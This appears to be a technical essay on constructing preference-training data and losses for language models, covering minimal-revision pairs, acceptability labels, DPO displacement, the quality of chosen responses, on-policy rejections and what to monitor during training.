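Every teaching set for this rule has at least 21 examples. The teacher needs a separate rejection to rule out each of the 20 looser rules that drop one required feature, because the rejected reply must lack only that required feature. The teacher also needs an accepted reply, because rejections never rule out a stricter rule.

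The teacher doesn't have to know the rule. A reply with all 40 features is acceptable under every rule in the class, so the learner can start from that reply, remove one feature at a time, and ask the teacher whether each result is acceptable. The 40 answers identify the rule.

Real replies don't come with a list of features, and it is hard to change one feature without disturbing others. The labels are also essential, because a learner told only that the full reply was better than each of the 20 damaged ones could not eliminate any rule. The case still supports building pairs around one difference and recording whether each response is acceptable.

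### Pairs that differ in one respect

In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4-turbo revise responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct with as few changes as possible, so that fewer differences could explain each preference. They used the revision as the preferred response and the original as the dispreferred one.

They compared these pairs with three other kinds, all for the same 32,000 prompts. They also tested a loss of their own, APO-zero:

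$$\mathcal{L} = -\sigma(r^+) + \sigma(r^-), \qquad r^{\pm} = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^{\pm} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{\pm} \mid x)}.$$

Here the push on each response weakens separately, as that response's probability moves away from its starting value. If β is 0.1, the preferred response's log probability hasn't changed and the dispreferred one's has fallen by 30, the upward push on the preferred response is 5.5 times as strong as the downward push on the dispreferred one. In DPO the two are always equally strong.

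The table shows the largest gain, in percentage points, on two versions of a test with known answers. Overlap is the share of a pair's distinct tokens that appear in both responses.

| Preferred and dispreferred responses | Overlap | DPO, June | APO-zero, June | DPO, August | APO-zero, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo's revision over Llama's response | 43% | 0.55 | 7.65 | 5.05 | 5.95 |
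| Better over worse of two Llama responses | 39% | 4.00 | 4.65 | 5.20 | 5.35 |
| Better over worse response from other models | 18% | 1.10 | 0.80 | 4.30 | 4.65 |
| GPT-4-turbo's own response over Llama's | 24% | −5.00 | −1.70 | −3.10 | −4.85 |

The most informative comparison is between the first and last rows. In both, GPT-4-turbo wrote the preferred response and Llama wrote the dispreferred one, but training on revisions improved results on both tests with either loss, while training on fresh responses worsened them. Controlling how the two responses differ therefore seems to matter.

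The evidence that revisions beat ordinary pairs of Llama's own responses is weaker. With DPO, revisions did worse, and with APO-zero their lead was 3 points in June but only 0.6 in August. Each method's score comes from the best of 18 checkpoints, chosen using the test itself, which inflates all the scores.

The revisions weren't very minimal either. In one example, Llama miscounted the Paris restaurants in a table, and GPT-4-turbo corrected the number but also added a remark about Paris as a culinary capital. After DPO on the revised pairs, the model's responses to a different set of prompts were 966 characters longer on average, so it had probably learned to elaborate as well as to be correct.

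### Close pairs and displacement

Razin and colleagues instead recommend pairs with clearly distinct responses, because training on two responses that the model represents similarly can make the preferred one less likely. The two recommendations conflict only if responses with similar wording also have similar representations in the model.

Similar wording may often not cause displacement, a fall in the probability of preferred responses during training. When Razin and colleagues grouped comparisons by edit distance, training on almost every group raised that probability, including groups of closely worded pairs. Chen and colleagues point out that the studies linking similarity to displacement measured similarity in different ways. These measures can disagree. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that responses with similar quality scores tended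 to be further apart in an embedding model, which represents texts as lists of numbers. They suspect that the embedding model was at fault.

The small-step formula for DPO suggests how to reconcile the two recommendations. If $d = g^+ - g^-$ is the difference between the gradients of the two log probabilities, a small step along d changes the preferred response's log probability, relative to the amount by which it widens the gap, by

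$$\frac{g^+ \cdot d}{\|d\|^2}.$$

If two responses are nearly alike to the model, d is short. Halving its length without changing its direction doubles this ratio, whether the ratio is positive or negative. Training on a close pair can therefore greatly raise or lower the probability of the preferred response before the gap widens much. Whether it rises or falls depends on the sign of $g^+ \cdot d$, which edit distance does not measure.

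A developer could therefore write pairs that differ in one relevant respect, then discard those for which this product is negative. Computing the product requires two gradients per pair, and its sign could change during training because it describes only the next small step.

To test this, researchers could take one set of acceptable responses and pair each response with four rejected ones of equal length. Two of the rejected responses would differ from the acceptable one in one relevant respect, and the other two would differ in several. In each group of two, the product would be positive for one and negative for the other. The researchers would then train a separate model on each of the four kinds of pair and measure the probability of the preferred responses, the share of new samples that are acceptable, and performance on prompts where irrelevant features no longer predict the better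 response.

Developers could have both clear reasons and stable training if pairs with one difference and a positive product did best on all three, but they would have to choose between the two if such pairs were very rare. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' datasets cannot settle this, because the preferred responses also differ from one dataset to another and the reported similarities are all textual.

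Developers already have several ways to build pairs around a single difference. For agents that operate web pages, *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training with reinforcement learning, recommends finding two attempts that reached the same page and then diverged. For instance, one might set a priority field to "High" as instructed while the other sets it to "Low". The pair contains only that step, so training doesn't penalize the good steps in the failed attempt. This works when a checker judges every step and different attempts reach identical states, which is harder to arrange in conversation.

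*Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains in two stages. The first compares the best strategy for a problem with each alternative, and the second compares better and worse executions of the same strategy. *TD-DPO* (2026), which deals with dialogue for autism interventions, builds pairs that differ in a few key tokens and weights those tokens differently from the shared ones.

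### Whether either response is acceptable

Training on a preference pair can make a model worse if the model is already better than both responses. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues give the example of a model that usually scores 9 out of 10 and trains on pairs of responses that score 8 and 6. Raising the probability of the better response could lower the model's usual score. This can happen in practice, because models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote about 80% of the preferred responses in UltraFeedback.

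For such data they propose a second loss, APO-down, which lowers the probability of both responses but lowers that of the dispreferred one more. On the pairs written by other models, APO-down gave larger gains than any other loss they tried, 2.70 points on the June test and 4.80 on the August test. On the revisions, which were better than what Llama wrote, it made the model worse on both tests. The right loss therefore depends on how good the responses are relative to the model's own, which a comparison between the two responses doesn't show.

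Adding acceptability labels requires at most two more questions per pair, and only one if the annotator finds the better response unacceptable.

A pair with one acceptable and one unacceptable response works as a correction. A pair of acceptable responses shows only a preference, and training the model to make one of them less likely risks over-restriction. If both responses are unacceptable, the developer has two rejections and still needs an acceptable response from another source.

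Current practice often discards this last group. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that samples four responses per prompt and has another model score their helpfulness from 1 to 10. It pairs the best with the worst only if the best scores above 6 and the gap is at least 2. This keeps the model from learning to imitate poor responses, but it also drops the prompts on which the model always fails, where an acceptable response from a person or a stronger model is most needed.

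A response that is acceptable to a user is not always useful for training. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues note that the same response can improve a weak model and make a stronger one worse, so a fixed label of "desirable" can become outdated as the model improves.

### The quality of preferred responses

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) measured how much the chosen and rejected responses each contribute to training. They used a reward model to sort responses to 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts into five grades, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model on different combinations of grades. The table shows how often an AI judge preferred the trained model's answers to those of a fixed competitor, adjusted for length. Before training, the rate was 12.7%.

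| Preferred response | Dispreferred response | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% |
| Best | High | 33.6% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% |

Better preferred responses raised the win rate by almost 11 points, while worse dispreferred ones raised it by about 3. In a separate test, Pan and colleagues kept the preferred responses identical and found that widening the gap between them and the dispreferred ones added 0.8 to 1.4 points. A developer with a limited budget should therefore spend it on the preferred responses first. However, a reward model graded the responses and an AI judged the results, and both may give higher scores to the same style.

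Pan and colleagues explain the finding with a formula for the model that minimises the DPO loss. If $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the distributions from which the preferred and dispreferred responses come, independently of each other, that model satisfies

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

When β is 1 and the dispreferred responses come from the reference model, the right-hand side reduces to $\pi_w$, so the trained model can only match the preferred responses. They conclude that the quality of those responses limits what DPO can achieve.

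With the usual small β, however, the formula implies that DPO can go well beyond the preferred responses. Suppose that 60% of preferred responses contain bullet points, against 40% of dispreferred responses and 40% of the reference model's. With β at 1, the trained model would use bullet points 60% of the time. With β at 0.1, the ratio is raised to the tenth power, and the model would use them 99.95% of the time. DPO can exaggerate good differences as well as bad ones, which fits the gains from delta learning. Choosing high-quality responses therefore does not remove the need to control irrelevant differences between the preferred and dispreferred ones.

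They also state a theorem that a DPO step does not change the probability of a response that never appears in the data. This cannot be true of language models in general, since training on a comparison between "No" and "Never" raised the probability of "Yes". It is still true, as a weaker claim, that the loss contains nothing to favour a good response missing from the data.

### Imitating accepted responses

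A developer can also train the model to imitate accepted responses, in addition to comparing them with others. This avoids the downward push, but it works only if the accepted responses are better than the model's own.

Pang and colleagues show both outcomes on UltraFeedback. When they trained a Llama 3 8B model to imitate all the preferred responses, its length-adjusted win rate fell from 3.73% to 0.27%, whereas DPO raised it to 9.37%. The win rate rose to 14.42% when they used DPO on most of the pairs and imitated the preferred responses only from the 7,387 pairs with the closest quality scores. But on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, this mixed method scored 16.6%, below the 20.4% for DPO alone.

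Imitation was also the best use of GPT-4-turbo's fresh responses in D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' experiments. It raised the scores by 2.45 and 5.05 points, while DPO on the same responses lowered them. If the accepted responses are excellent but differ from the model's own in many uncontrolled ways, imitating them looks safer than contrasting the two.

### Rejections from the current model

Rejections drawn from the current model target mistakes it still makes, and they carry less risk of squeezing than rejections of text it would never write. But a response isn't informative merely because the model wrote it. If responses come from the current model without any selection, the average gradient of their log probabilities is zero:

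$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = 0.$$

Pushing such responses down therefore has almost no effect on average, so a model can learn from its own mistakes only if someone identifies them. Pan and colleagues prove that if the preferred responses are fixed and the dispreferred ones are unselected samples of this kind, DPO with a small β is nearly the same as imitating the preferred responses. In their experiments, DPO in this setting had a win rate of 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for imitation.

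Finding mistakes takes more sampling as they become rarer. Suppose a model refuses 80% of the time on every unsafe prompt. Two samples contain one refusal and one compliant response only 32% of the time. With four samples, the chance of getting at least one of each is 59%, and with 16 it is 97%. Developers who draw only two samples will mostly compare two refusals, as in the experiment where safety training made refusals less common.

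A fixed dataset has the advantage of *coverage*, meaning it can include kinds of response that the current model rarely produces but a better model would. Razin and colleagues cite several proofs, including one by Song and colleagues (2024), that DPO succeeds if its data cover enough of the possible responses, and they cite others for data collected during training. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) combines the two in a simplified mathematical setting. It proves that a well-designed sampling method, which developers can compute before training starts, guarantees nearly the best possible coverage in every later round.

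Small amounts of on-policy data, meaning responses from the model being trained, can help. When Pan and colleagues replaced 10% of their data with such responses, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4% when the preferred responses were high-quality, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor. Replacing 20% was no better. The high-quality mixture also lowered the score on a test of truthfulness from 58.6% to 56.7%. Pan and colleagues warn that relying too heavily on on-policy data can make training unstable.

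Zhang and colleagues also mix on-policy rejections with some from the dataset, and their tests suggest that the two sources complement each other.

### Reasons for rejection

A learner can learn far more from a stated reason than from another rejected example. Suppose again that a rule requires 20 of 40 features and the teacher rejects random replies. If the teacher names one missing required feature each time, chosen at random, the learner hears all 20 after about 72 rejections on average. If the teacher lists every missing required feature each time, it takes about six. The learner still needs an accepted reply, or a promise that the list is complete, to know that the rule requires nothing else.

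Asking annotators for reasons takes more of their time and adds a new source of error. Unlike a mistaken label, which misleads the learner about one reply, a mistaken reason can mislead it about every reply with the feature named. Developers can limit both problems by asking for reasons only when the replies in a pair differ in several ways, since a single difference already shows the reason. The checker in *What Broke & Why* records a reason with every verdict, so when a program does the judging, collecting reasons may take almost no extra time.

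### Losses that protect the preferred response

If the pairs are already fixed, a developer can change the loss instead. *DPO-Positive*, which Pal and colleagues introduced in 2024, subtracts a penalty inside the DPO formula whenever the preferred response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)} - \lambda \max\!\left(0, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}\right)\right]\right).$$

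With β at 0.1, the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.60 when the preferred response's log probability rises by 1 and the rejected response's falls by 1. The loss falls by the same amount when the preferred response's log probability falls by 1 and the rejected response's falls by 3. With λ at 5, the DPO-Positive loss is also 0.60 in the first case but rises to 0.85 in the second, so lowering both probabilities in this way no longer reduces the loss.

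The right λ depends on the pair. Once the preferred response's probability starts to fall, the penalty makes the upward push on it 1 + λ times as strong. In the "No" and "Never" example, λ would have to be about 20 to stop the initial fall.

*Rethinking DPO* (2025) traces part of the problem to the logarithm. Raising a preferred response's probability from 0.01 to 1 changes its logarithm by the same amount as lowering a dispreferred response's from 0.01 to 0.0001, but only the second can continue without limit. The paper reports that both its bounded loss and DPO with an added imitation term make preferred responses more likely.

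Pang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback with several remedies for displacement. In their comparison, making preferred responses more likely did not improve the model's answers.

| Training | Length-adjusted win rate |
|---|---|
| Before preference training | 3.73% |
| DPO | 9.37% |
| DPO with an imitation term | 4.25% |
| DPO-Positive | 4.53% |
| DPO on the 50% of pairs kept by CHES | 6.16% |
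| DPO on the 90% of pairs kept by CHES | 8.13% |

All four remedies did worse than plain DPO. Computing the CHES scores also took 50 minutes on hardware that could train on the full dataset in 40. Displacement may be mostly benign in general conversation, where many responses are good, so preventing it would bring little benefit and weaken the useful part of DPO. The remedies might also have done better with different settings, but these results are a reason to keep them for cases where displacement does harm, as it did to refusals.

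DPO-Shift, which weakens the downward push, has a similar drawback because it narrows the gap between the responses. Yang and colleagues suggest either keeping the weight constant or changing it steadily during training. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* tests the second option with a schedule that gradually moves weight from the upward push to the downward push. This schedule gave higher win rates than DPO on three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. But removing the downward push entirely during early training lowered win rates, so such a schedule needs testing on held-out data.

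### What to measure during training

Because the DPO loss can improve while both responses become less likely, developers should track the log probabilities of preferred and dispreferred responses separately, on pairs kept out of training. Zhang and colleagues use such measurements to decide when to stop training. This takes little compute, since the model only has to process a fixed set of texts at each checkpoint. Log probabilities can fall severely on a few prompts without changing the average much, so developers should also check the worst cases separately.

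These measurements cannot replace reading what the model writes. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tracked 100 held-out pairs from each dataset, and the curves for GPT-4-turbo's revisions and for its fresh responses looked very similar. Yet training on the revisions improved the model, while training on the fresh responses mostly damaged it.

Benchmark scores can also mislead. In one of their runs, a length-adjusted win rate rose by 1.87 points while the average response grew by 10,001 characters, a change that anyone reading a few samples would have noticed.

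Developers have to read more responses to find rare failures. If 1% of responses are unacceptable, a developer has to check about 300 independent samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Some prompts should have several quite different acceptable responses. If the model used to give all of them and now gives only one, it has become over-restrictive, which a count of unacceptable responses would not reveal.
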